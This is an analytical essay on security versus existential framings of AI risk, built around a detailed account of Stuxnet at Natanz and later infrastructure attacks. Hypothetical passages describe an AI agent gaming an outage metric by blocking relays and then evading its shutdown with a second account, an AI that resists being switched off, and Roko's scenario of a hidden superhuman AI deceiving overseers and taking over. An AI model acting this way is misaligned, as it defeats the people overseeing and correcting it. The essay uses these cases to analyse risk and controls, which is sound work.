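# Security and existential framings of AI risk, and what Stuxnet shows about ordinary engineering controls

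## What the two framings claim and how Stuxnet entered the argument

The security framing and the existential framing are two ways of judging the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). People who take the security framing think AI threats are best handled with the methods engineers already use against hackers and equipment failures, such as access limits, monitoring and recovery. People who take the existential framing think AI risk should be judged first by the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

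Writers on both sides cite Stuxnet, a worm, or program that copies itself from computer to computer. According to a volume of papers from the Project on Nuclear Issues, Stuxnet's purpose was to take over industrial control systems, the computers, sensors and controllers that run physical equipment. In 2009 and 2010 it damaged centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant.

### The strongest case for each framing

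The security framing focuses on protecting the systems that attackers target. Anyone who wants to black out a city has to reach the controls of its power grid. A utility that guards the route to those controls gains some protection against every intruder who needs that route, whether a foreign army, a thief or a program acting on its own. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this reason that the main defences belong "downstream" of the AI model. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk.

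The existential framing starts from the size of the possible loss. A society can recover from a burnt-out substation but not from extinction, so even a small probability of extinction may outweigh many lesser harms. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recounts that in 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

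Some writers claim far more than a small probability. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He reasons that recent progress makes it practically possible to build systems with that power within the century, and that people will build them if they can because of incentives and failures of coordination. He adds that getting such systems to share their designers' goals looks like a hard technical problem. Brookings, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, gives the usual reason why a system with the wrong goals would act against people. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls its surroundings, so a very capable system may adopt survival and control as subgoals and treat anyone who tries to switch it off as an obstacle. A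 reader who doubts one of these steps can reject Dung's date or his confidence and still consider the risk serious.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Much of the dispute turns on who or what causes the harm, and a single power grid can supply an example of each possibility.

Misuse occurs when people direct an AI system to do harm and it does what they want. For example, a criminal gang might tell an AI agent to break into a utility's network and open the circuit breakers. An agent is a model connected to tools that takes many steps towards a goal without approval of each one.

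A misaligned AI system pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose the utility itself runs an agent and tells it to minimize recorded outages. Disconnecting an overloaded transformer counts as an outage, so the agent blocks the protective relays that do this. An overloaded transformer then burns out, although nobody intended any harm.

Loss of control occurs when the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. The utility's engineers notice the blocked relays and cancel the agent's password, but the agent has already created a second account and keeps issuing commands. If an engineer then drives to the substation and disconnects the equipment by hand, the loss of control lasts only an afternoon.

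Whether that afternoon counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) quotes two official ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which covers the substation. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes it. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". Earlier safety writers mostly held that people either had control of a sufficiently capable system or had lost it, and that losing it was an existential risk.

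Loss of control is more usefully treated as a matter of degree. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts cases by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" does some harm but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. The substation case is a deviation, so containing it does not show that people could contain anything worse.

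Safety engineers use "loss of control" in an older and broader sense, which Barrett and colleagues adapt to AI. In their method, control is lost when a system leaves set safety limits. This can happen in a chemical plant that has no AI. An AI component can also contribute to an accident while working exactly as trained, because the fault may lie in how the system's parts interact. The method doesn't depend on assumptions about the AI's goals, so it suits the security framing well.

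### One worm, two lessons

In October 2016 the physicist Stephen Hawking repeated his warning that powerful AI could end humanity. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, then published a reply by the cognitive scientist Bradley C. Love, who had posted a nearly identical text, *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence* (2016), on his own website that May. Love granted that humans could design AI to kill, but said that this would be "people killing each other, not some self-aware machine". His example was Stuxnet, which Western governments had released against industrial infrastructure. He expected that later viruses might be cleverer and deadlier, but saw this as people using whatever technology they have against each other, as they long have. The May version concludes more sharply that, for the foreseeable future, machines threaten people only when humans direct them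 "by malice or through carelessness".

Stuxnet is good evidence that people use software to wreck each other's machinery, but one case of human direction is weak evidence that harm arises "only" that way. Love's article itself describes a different way. He imagines an AI in charge of the US nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. A reactor melts down, the power grid fails for a while, and the AI infers from its sensors that the Soviet Union has attacked. The president, in a shaky voice, orders it to stand down, but the AI takes the shakiness as a sign of coercion and launches the missiles. Love classes this as human incompetence because the AI followed its programming. In the terms given above, it is misalignment followed by a complete loss of control and the end of humanity. Love therefore accepts that software could destroy humanity, but he denies that it would do so out of malice and thinks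 other dangers deserve the attention.

A writer called Roko used the worm for the opposite purpose in *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. (Skynet is the military AI that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films.) Roko was answering sceptics who could see no route from a computer program to human extinction, because computers have no arms or legs and people can turn them off. Others had replied by citing exotic inventions, such as molecular machines assembled from proteins. Roko thought drones, robots, cyberweapons and engineered germs would be enough if an AI strategist could coordinate them. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* also takes up the common question of how AIs could be dangerous without bodies.

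The scenario opens with a misaligned AI system that already far exceeds human ability and aims to disempower people. It works as an adviser inside an AI company, persuades the company to keep it secret, and supplies a steady flow of advances. Meanwhile it breaks into competitors' computers and installs copies of itself. Roko first mentions Stuxnet here, arguing that the damage the worm did in secret makes it seem plausible that a superhuman AI could hack rival companies and alter their models to serve it. Companies that shut down their adviser out of fear fall behind. Within a few years the United States, China and Russia all depend on robotic systems for their economies and armies, perhaps because the AI has stirred up a war to keep them racing. Roko considers this step the hard part, since an AI that killed everyone sooner would have nobody to run the economy. By the end, killing people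 is a minor step, and human experts are watching screens full of false information, as the technicians at Natanz once did.

Stuxnet is a precedent for two elements of this story. It was software that did physical damage, and it deceived the people in charge. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reports that code in an early version took over the monitoring system and kept the operator unaware of the attack. Nothing at Natanz is a precedent for an AI that persuades its owners to hide it, or for copies of one system that cooperate across rival states. The scenario assumes a hostile superhuman AI from the start.

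One LessWrong reader distinguished forecasting from "exploratory engineering", a self-contained sketch that often rests on assumptions almost nobody expects to hold, and someone replied that the post was a great example of such a sketch. Another commenter objected that the story "concedes the entire argument" for regulating the uses of AI rather than intelligence itself. The AI in the story kills with robot factories, drones and virus laboratories, so people who kept control of that equipment could block the last step. The commenter acknowledged that opponents might say the AI would be too persuasive for people to stay in charge, or that nobody could identify the dangerous equipment in advance, but argued that neither follows merely from the existence of a system more intelligent than humans.

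### The argument from precedent

That objection leads to the main argument for the security framing from the history of infrastructure attacks. Set out in premises, it runs:

1. Software has already damaged infrastructure.
2. The damage was bounded, and people repaired it.
3. Ordinary controls bounded the damage, or would have prevented it.
4. AI threats resemble these attacks in the respects that matter.

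Both camps accept that software has damaged infrastructure, and Roko's scenario depends on this as much as Love's article does. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than its usual breakage rate would explain, and thought Stuxnet could be the cause. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) described the limits of the damage, citing the same analysts' later estimate that the plant had about 9,000 centrifuges in all and that Iran went on stockpiling enriched uranium.

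The premise about ordinary controls needs more care, because damage can stay small for reasons unrelated to the defender. In this case, the attacker may have held back. The Institute for Science and International Security wrote that the early version of Stuxnet could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough of them to make the operator suspicious. If such restraint limited the losses, they are not evidence that the plant's defences worked. Similarly, a claim that better controls would have prevented the attack is useful only if it shows which control would have done so and how.

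Most of the disagreement is about how closely AI threats resemble past attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the likelihood and severity of loss of control depend heavily on where people deploy a system, including how critical the environment is (energy grids are one example), what channels the system has for affecting the world, and which actions it is permitted to take. AI threats resemble past attacks in that an AI agent with no path to a grid's controls is in the same position as any other program without one. It is unclear whether a much more capable system would stay in that position. Barrett and colleagues, who are applying safety engineering to AI and have reason to want it to carry over, call it an open question whether their framework would apply to AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, and say there can currently be no evidence on this.

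How closely AI threats must resemble earlier attacks depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. The most modest conclusion is that ordinary controls are worth having. This requires only that some AI threats use the same routes as earlier attacks and that controls on those routes stop some of them.

The stronger conclusion that ordinary controls deserve priority requires comparing them with other uses of the same money and attention. Brookings makes this kind of ranking when it advises policymakers to spend most of their effort on AI harms more urgent than extinction. It also holds that protection against existential risk will become necessary as AI approaches general intelligence, and it does not claim that present measures will be enough. Brookings based its ranking partly on the judgement, in July 2025, that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician.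 That judgement is now out of date, so the ranking needs a new argument.

The strongest conclusion is that ordinary controls suffice, but evidence that they are worth having does not establish this. Suppose, using invented figures, that a set of controls cuts the yearly chance of a harm by nine tenths. If the harm is a week-long blackout and the chance drops from 10% to 1%, most people would be content. If the harm is extinction and the chance drops from 1% to 0.1%, the controls have worked equally well and are worth even more, but the remaining risk comes to almost 10% over a century. To show that controls suffice, one has to look at how much risk is left, because the amount they remove shows only that they are worth having.

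The historical record is also a poor guide to the remaining risks, because people compiled it after they had recovered. It would not include a catastrophe that nobody could repair, however likely one had been, so a long list of repaired damage is weak evidence that all damage is repairable.

One person can therefore hold both framings, because the existential framing concerns which harm to weigh first and the security framing concerns which defences to use. They conflict when someone claims that the defences are enough. An abstract for The Conversation's *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea* (2023) says that AI could in theory kill large numbers of humans, but that this depends in large part on humans deciding to give it executive control. Stix and colleagues go further on both harm and defences. They include human extinction in their scale and think it highly unlikely that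 society will never face a loss-of-control threat. They recommend measures familiar to any network administrator, such as limiting an AI system to the permissions its task requires, a rule known as least privilege, and monitoring what it does. They also warn that a highly advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more permissions, a risk most network administrators have not had to consider.

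## What Stuxnet did at Natanz and what limited it

Whether ordinary controls bounded the damage at Natanz depends on how the plant worked and what the code did to it.

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs need. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into a tall metal cylinder, the rotor, which spins about a thousand times a second. Heavier molecules move towards the wall, so the gas nearer the middle is slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many into a cascade and pass the gas from stage to stage. At the time of the attacks, a cascade at Natanz held 164 centrifuges in 15 stages.

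In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the control-system analyst Ralph Langner traces the IR-1, the centrifuge model used at Natanz, to a European design from around 1970 that Iran never managed to run reliably. Iran tolerated constant breakage because it could build centrifuges faster than they broke. It also fitted each one with a vibration sensor and shut-off valves. When a rotor began to shake, the valves isolated that centrifuge, and technicians could replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running. If too many centrifuges in one stage were cut off, the gas pressure rose and an exhaust valve released the excess. Langner calls this arrangement the Cascade Protection System.

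Programmable logic controllers, which are small rugged computers that directly operate machinery, ran both the valves and the motors. Each controller reads its sensors, works through a short program, sets its valves or motors, and starts again. It has no screen or keyboard, so engineers write the program on an ordinary Windows laptop and load it from there. The control room displays show values fetched from the controller, so anyone who can rewrite its program can change what the machinery does and what the operators see.

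### The way in

The control systems at Natanz had an air gap, meaning no network connected them to the outside world. But somebody still had to program the controllers, so laptops and memory sticks routinely crossed the gap.

The oldest recovered version of Stuxnet dates from 2007 at the latest, when someone submitted a copy to a public virus-scanning service. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec, 2013) reports that this version spread only through the project files where engineers keep a controller's program. The versions of 2009 and 2010 also copied themselves across local networks and onto USB sticks. Between them they exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, and some carried stolen digital certificates that made them look like legitimate software.

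According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through. From the copies it collected, Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. In one case, the same USB stick had infected three computers. In another, the first infection came only twelve hours after the attackers finished building the program.

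Accounts differ on who carried the code into the plant. Langner thinks contractors did, on laptops that were easier to infect than anything at Natanz and that the guards let them plug into the controllers. Albright and colleagues suggested that plant staff unknowingly brought it in from their personal computers. Symantec considered a willing insider possible. All of them were reasoning from the code and from how such plants work, without any witness accounts.

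### The check for the right plant

Once it reached a computer used for programming controllers, Stuxnet replaced the piece of Siemens software that communicated with them. It could then add its own instructions to a controller and hide them from an engineer who used that computer to read the program back.

Stuxnet checked a plant's equipment before doing any damage, and its sabotage routine never started if the checks failed. The 2007 version searched the labels that engineers had given to valves and sensors. It looked for module names from A21 to A28, which fit the names in use at Natanz, and for centrifuges numbered in the right arrangement of stages. The later version looked for one type of controller connected to at least 33 motor drives from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. It then monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they ran within the expected range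 of speeds.

### Two ways to break a rotor

The 2007 version attacked by raising the gas pressure in the centrifuges. It waited until the cascades had run steadily for some time, which could take a month. Then it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the controller's legitimate program and the control room screens. Meanwhile, it closed valves in up to six cascades so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not leave. The exhaust valves should have opened as the pressure rose, but Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the code had falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that a dangerous pressure registered as normal.

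The code ended each attack before the gas could solidify. Solidified gas would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once. Langner infers that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early and the failures to look like more bad luck. McDonald and colleagues thought the valve attack could have caused serious damage. They could not tell whether it had, but they took the attackers' later change of method as a sign that the valve attack had not fully met its goals.

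From 2009, Stuxnet used a new method, changing the speed of the rotors. An IR-1 normally turns about 1,064 times a second. Stuxnet set the motors to 1,410 turns a second for fifteen minutes and then let them return to normal. About 27 days later it set them to 2 and then back up again, over fifty minutes, and after another 27 days the cycle repeated. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds and may break, and at 1,410 turns a second it would probably fly apart.

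The motors may never have reached these extremes. Albright and colleagues calculated from the commanded rate of acceleration that a rotor would reach only 1,324 to 1,381 turns a second in fifteen minutes, depending on its starting speed. In the slow phase, it might have slowed by fewer than 200 turns a second. They thought the higher speeds could still destroy a rotor, but the number of rotors Stuxnet destroyed can't be determined from the code alone.

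The two attacks also produced false readings in different ways. Langner points out that only the pressure attack played a recording back to the operators, although popular accounts usually describe one in the speed attack. During the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program, so the rotor speed stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any display that fetched it would have kept showing the last normal speed. Rotor speed hardly varies in ordinary operation, so a frozen number looked right. Both methods worked because the operators' information came through the controllers that the attackers had taken over.

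### Discovery

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm. Over the following weeks other security companies analyzed it, Microsoft began patching the flaws, and the certificate authority revoked the stolen certificates. In August Iran's telecommunications provider blocked traffic to the servers the attackers had been using to update the worm.

By then the speed-changing version had been in circulation for at least a year and the pressure-changing version for nearly three. No antivirus company recognised the 2007 sample as malicious until six years after it was submitted. Langner argues that the later version gave the operation away because its collection of Windows exploits drew attention, whereas the earlier version had looked like an ordinary Siemens project. If the attackers had not become less careful, the earlier attack might still be unknown.

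### Counting the damage

Researchers know much more about Stuxnet's code than about its effects. While still analysing the code, Langner (2011) called what it was meant to do "hard fact", but said nobody could tell whether the objects that inspectors' cameras recorded leaving the plant were broken centrifuges.

The best evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors counted the centrifuges every few months. Their count of installed centrifuges peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. By the following February, workers had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one module, a total of 1,804 centrifuges. Iran replaced about 1,000 machines, or between 11% and 12% of the peak. Officials close to the agency had told Albright and colleagues that up to 10% of the machines failed in a normal year, so Iran lost roughly as many in a few months as it would ordinarily lose in a year.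 The timing is consistent with Stuxnet, but a batch of badly made centrifuges could also have caused the failures, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the motor drives Stuxnet targeted.

The effect on enrichment is even harder to measure. Output of enriched uranium rose during the same months and stayed higher afterwards, though well below what the machines should have produced. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years, but does not show how he reached that figure. Rising output does not rule out a delay, since output might have grown faster without the attack, but any estimate of the delay depends on a guess about what Iran would otherwise have achieved.

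By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, about 60% of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 other countries. The technical reports connect the worm with physical damage at only one plant, Natanz.

### What kept the harm small

That contrast was due to the attackers, who wrote Stuxnet to do harm only where it found its intended target. It found none on nearly all of those 100,000 computers. But their precautions were incomplete, because the later version still contained unfinished remains of the pressure attack. Symantec noticed that these could have altered three values in an unrelated controller by an unlucky coincidence.

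The attackers also programmed the worm to stop spreading, the first version in July 2009 and the later ones in June 2012. This probably did little to limit it. The worm had spread around the world well before the second date, and stopping the spread would not have cleaned controllers that were already infected. Langner found that the attackers could not switch off the code on those controllers. Somebody at Natanz would have had to reload them from a clean computer.

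The attackers' wish for secrecy did more to limit the damage. Langner describes Stuxnet as a "low-yield weapon", built to shorten the centrifuges' working lives and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. He estimates that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack. He also warns that other attackers may want their victims to know who hit them, and would then have no reason to hold back.

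Inside the plant, though, Iran's spare centrifuges and the slow pace of enrichment may have limited the damage more than the attackers' restraint did. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had about 5,000 more available. Langner calculates from this that destroying every running machine at once would not have delayed the programme beyond the two years he attributes to the slow attack. He cites Pakistan, which lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. Iran was also building up its stockpile over years, so if it lost a month's production, it still had everything it had already made. A hospital or a power grid doesn't have that leeway, because it has to deliver its service every hour.

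Iran had kept a large reserve of spare centrifuges because the machines were unreliable, and the spares happened to help against sabotage too. Neither the spares nor the slow process was a defence in the usual sense.

### How much credit the defences earn

In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said that vigilance had caught the virus and prevented it from doing harm. Within days, President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. Salehi's version is hard to believe. The public discovery came from a foreign company, and a former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team had done no testing of its own in 2010 and had followed his published findings.

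The air gap did not keep the code out, which is the case's clearest lesson against trusting a single barrier. But it meant the attackers could not count on reaching the controllers over the internet, so they had to build everything the attack needed into the worm before releasing it. Symantec guessed that this took five to ten core developers about six months, with many other people in support, and that they needed a replica of the equipment for testing. Langner thinks they must have tested on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas. Few groups could do that, although the expense was due as much to the plant's unusual design and the attackers' secrecy as to the air gap.

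The Cascade Protection System is more likely to have limited the damage. A rotor that shatters can destroy its neighbours, but during the speed attack the system would have cut off each broken centrifuge, and the plant could empty the gas from a failing cascade. Symantec told Albright and colleagues that it had found nothing in the code to prevent the gas from being emptied, so the system may have saved many machines. It could do this because the attackers left it alone during the speed attack. They had already written code to disable it for the pressure attack, and Langner says that a small piece of that code would have been enough to disable it in the speed attack too.

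The pressure attack targeted the protection system. An independent safety system is equipment, separate from the normal controls, that brings a plant to a safe state if limits are exceeded. The protection system at Natanz had its own controllers, but laptops could reprogram them as well as the motor controllers. The system protected against faulty centrifuges but was not designed to resist an intruder.

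Iran's existing defences helped modestly by making the attack harder, and they may have saved some rotors. If the premise about ordinary controls means that existing defences limited the damage, Natanz gives it little support.

### Could better engineering have exposed the attack?

The premise can also mean that ordinary controls would have prevented the attack, and on this reading the case supports the security framing better. Langner's account describes many chances to detect the attack that the engineers missed. The speed attack blocked the controllers' normal program for up to an hour at a time, which the standard diagnostic tools could have revealed. If the plant used the Siemens monitoring software, which Langner could not establish, infected computers also queried the controllers every five seconds for data that no legitimate program used. A search for one file name would have shown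 whether a programming laptop was infected. Someone standing in the cascade hall without ear protection might have heard 164 centrifuges change speed together.

Two ordinary measures would have made detection depend less on luck. The first is to measure important quantities independently. A speed sensor wired to its own display, with no connection to the controller, would have shown the rotors spinning too fast while the control-room screens showed a normal speed. Detecting the pressure attack would also have required a separate gauge, because the code had interfered with the calibration of the existing ones. The second measure is to compare the program in a controller with a trusted copy, using a clean computer because an infected laptop would have hidden the changes.

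Neither measure needs a theory of who the attacker is or what he wants. That favours conventional engineering, but hindsight makes it look easier than it was. The staff at Natanz saw broken centrifuges all the time and had no particular reason to suspect software, and engineers who don't believe their screens can be wrong will not pay for a second gauge.

Langner criticizes the products sold as protection against another Stuxnet. Antivirus programs look for malicious code that is already known. Firewalls and air gaps do not stop a contractor who walks up to the control cabinet. Patches arrive late, if at all, and Stuxnet's attack on the controllers mostly used legitimate features that no patch would remove. But he thinks that if defenders spent years redesigning their plants and changing how they run them, only states could carry out such attacks. His criticism is of quick fixes and does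 not weaken the case for independent checks.

It can be hard to make a check independent, as the sabotage program fast16 shows. Its core parts date from 2005, and SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) was the first public analysis of it. The program altered the results of high-precision calculations. It spread through a whole facility so that every computer would give the same wrong answers, and a scientist who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine would not have caught the error.

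According to Symantec's *Fast16* (2026), the malware targeted two engineering programs that can simulate explosions. It interfered only when a simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only under the shock of an implosion bomb. It then reported pressures far below the true ones. The victims may have noticed something, because the attackers seem to have added support for an older release of the software after covering a newer one. That would make sense if users had gone back to the old release and the attackers had followed them. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Fast16 Malware* (2026), thinks a state almost certainly wrote the program, probably the United States, and says that Iran was the target.

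Fast16 also suggests that the historical record leaves out some of the most successful attacks, because an attack that works by looking like an honest mistake may never be discovered. The first public analysis of Fast16 came some two decades after its creation, and nobody has established how much harm it did.

### Autonomy in spreading and in choosing

People sometimes call Stuxnet autonomous, and it was in the sense that it could operate without further instructions. Its makers needed it to work on networks they could not reach, so they built the whole plan into the code. It copied itself between computers, checked for its target, timed its attack and hid its activity. Copies on the same network passed updates to each other. After Iran cut off the attackers' servers in August 2010, any copies still running continued without them. Its makers could neither direct nor recall these copies, which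 meets a loose definition of loss of control, although the code was doing what they had built it to do.

Stuxnet could not choose its own goals or how to pursue them. The closest it came to making a decision was in the 2007 version, which scored the cascades by their layout and attacked the six with the highest scores, using a formula its developers had fixed in advance. If the formula or the plan no longer suited the plant, the code could not devise another approach. Langner notes that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each cascade, and that this change alone would have made the pressure attack useless. When the attackers wanted to switch from pressure to speed, people had to write a new version and find a way to get it into the plant.

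This rigidity limited the harm, as did the spare centrifuges, but it is the limit a capable AI agent would most likely remove. An attacker that could revise its plan inside an isolated plant would not have to get everything right before going in. Obstacles at Natanz, such as an unfamiliar layout or an unexpected change of equipment, would slow it down instead of defeating it. A separate gauge would still show the true speed of the rotors, unless the attacker had found a way to reach the gauge too.

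## Ordinary engineering controls and the attacks that tested them

The Natanz attack tested only a few of the usual controls, and the attackers wanted to stay hidden. Since then, attackers have targeted power grids, a refinery, pipelines and water systems, often without caring whether anyone noticed. Engineers try to protect such facilities with defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not cause the harm. Each layer depends on attackers lacking a particular ability, which they have often turned out to have.

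### Least privilege

Under least privilege, a clerk who has to read the load on a substation gets an account that can display the load but cannot open a circuit breaker. The rule limits what an intruder can do with a stolen account, but it doesn't keep intruders out. It helps most when the stolen account has few permissions.

On 23 December 2015 attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, striking all three within half an hour. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, reports that the attackers began by emailing Word and Excel files to office staff. The files installed malware if the reader allowed them to run their built-in commands. The attackers then collected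 passwords from the office network and used them to log in to the control network through the companies' own remote-access connection, which apparently asked for no second proof of identity. They opened the breakers with the companies' own control software. None of their malware could have done that, so a tool that looked only for malware would have missed the step that cut the power.

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes attacks on 29 December 2025 against at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. At most of the farms, the attackers did not have to steal a password, because the controller that connected the site to the grid operator still had a factory account named "Default" with permission to replace the controller's built-in software. The attackers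 logged in and loaded a corrupted version, which made the controllers restart endlessly. Some of the farms' operator computers had an administrator password other than the usual default. The attackers failed to break it and left those computers undamaged.

Least privilege can't remove every dangerous account, because somebody has to be able to reprogram the controllers. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion piece, points out that an attacker who takes over an engineer's workstation gains a route that the plant created on purpose. The programming laptops at Natanz were such a route.

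### Segmentation and one-way links

Segmentation means dividing a network into parts and restricting the traffic between them. A utility might keep its office computers in one part and its controllers in another, with a firewall between them that allows only a few listed kinds of message through. To reach the controllers, an intruder on the office network must find a permitted route or take over the firewall. Segmentation works only if the engineers know about every route.

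Barriers inside a network matter most when malware spreads by itself. In June 2017 a data-destroying program called NotPetya got into companies through a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then copied itself across networks far outside Ukraine. Unlike Stuxnet, it was not designed to damage only one kind of plant, so its reach depended largely on how well each victim's network was divided. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* cites an estimate of more than ten billion dollars in damage.

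Segmentation helped Colonial Pipeline less. Its line carries fuel to the US East Coast, and in May 2021 criminals put ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays, on its office network. The company shut the pipeline down itself for several days, while drivers in several states panicked and queued for petrol. A firewall can't prevent such a loss if the company needs its office systems to do business, or can't be sure that the intruder has stayed inside them. Ransomware does sometimes spread from office networks to control networks, as it did at a gas operator in February 2020 that Hammer describes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*. It encrypted the systems behind the operators' screens but did not affect the controllers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that the operator had not lost control.

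Segmentation failed at a second Polish heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers' route back from the damaged controllers. Polish grid operators require wind farms to communicate with them over a serial link, a simple connection that carries only a narrow set of messages. This makes it harder for an intruder at a wind farm to reach the grid operator's network. One farm complied, but the mobile router that carried the link also had an ordinary network port for administration, which was connected to a part of the farm's network the attackers already controlled.

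They logged in to the router at the wind farm and passed through it into a private mobile network that the grid operator ran. Any device on that network could contact any other, including a controller at the heating plant whose administrator account still had the factory password. From there the attackers entered the plant's control network. The rule about the serial link had not covered the router's second port. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack by this route, and its survey found that such open private networks were common in Poland.

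A one-way link, or data diode, is a stricter barrier than a firewall. It is an optical connection with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so readings can leave the plant but no command can enter by that path, whatever software an intruder controls. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* recommends such links for people who only need to monitor a plant, and warns against relying on software permissions to make access "read only". A data diode is unsuitable where someone has to send commands from a distance, as at an unstaffed wind farm, and it would not have stopped malware carried in on laptops and memory sticks, as at Natanz. None of these attackers is known to have encountered one, so the case for using it is based more on how it physically works than on experience of attacks.

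### Independent safety systems

A refinery's independent safety system shuts the process down through its own sensors, controllers and valves. Carcano, in *TRITON*, calls it the last line of automated defence. Its designers planned for faults and assumed that whatever broke the normal controls would be unlikely to break the safety system at the same time, but a saboteur can set out to break both.

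According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute and others hacked a refinery outside the United States between May and September 2017 and installed malware called Triton on its safety system. The malware was meant to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. Instead it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. These are allegations in an indictment, not court findings.

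The safety system should have been independent of the normal controls, so that attackers could not reach it through them. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* reports that the plant had already connected the two, which gave the attackers a path to the workstation for programming the safety system.

An error in the attack and a design decision both helped save the refinery. Engineers had built the safety controllers to stop the process when the controllers themselves malfunctioned, so the attackers' mistake caused a shutdown rather than an explosion. Without the mistake, the refinery might have kept running with no working protection, and the attackers could have waited for an accident or caused one.

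Afterwards the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended measures that involved almost no software. The safety controllers have a physical key switch with a position for programming, and an attacker on the network can't turn it. The centre advised plants to remove the key and lock it away, to show operators an alarm whenever the switch is in the programming position, and to clean any laptop from another network before connecting it.

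### Monitoring

Monitoring software records logins, network traffic and changes to files, and raises an alarm or blocks a program when something looks wrong. It depends on attacks looking different from ordinary work and on somebody responding in time. The Ukrainian companies apparently had nobody watching the control network, and SANS and E-ISAC think this helped the attackers stay inside for six months or more.

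At the larger Polish heat and power plant, monitoring stopped an attack in progress. The attackers had gained control of the server that manages the plant's Windows computers and used it to send out a wiper, a program that destroys files. The antivirus software did not recognise it. A separate monitoring tool had placed decoy files on the computers, and when the wiper began to alter those files, the tool stopped it on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a slightly modified wiper the same day and failed again. However, they started at least one server under a different operating system and overwrote parts of its disks.

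The plant had also missed an earlier chance to secure its network. Between March and July 2025, an intruder explored the same network, focusing on computers with "scada" in their names, a common term for control-room systems. The monitoring tool detected a probable attempt to steal passwords, and in July the intruder copied the plant's entire database of accounts. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attacker returned later, but if the plant responded to the warning, it did not close every way in. Late in the year, someone logged in through remote-access accounts that still required no second proof of identity, then moved between computers with the same remote desktop tool the staff used.

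### Manual operation

When the control system is under attack, staff can disconnect it and operate the valves and breakers by hand. This works only if the equipment has hand controls, enough trained people can reach it, and restarting it is safe.

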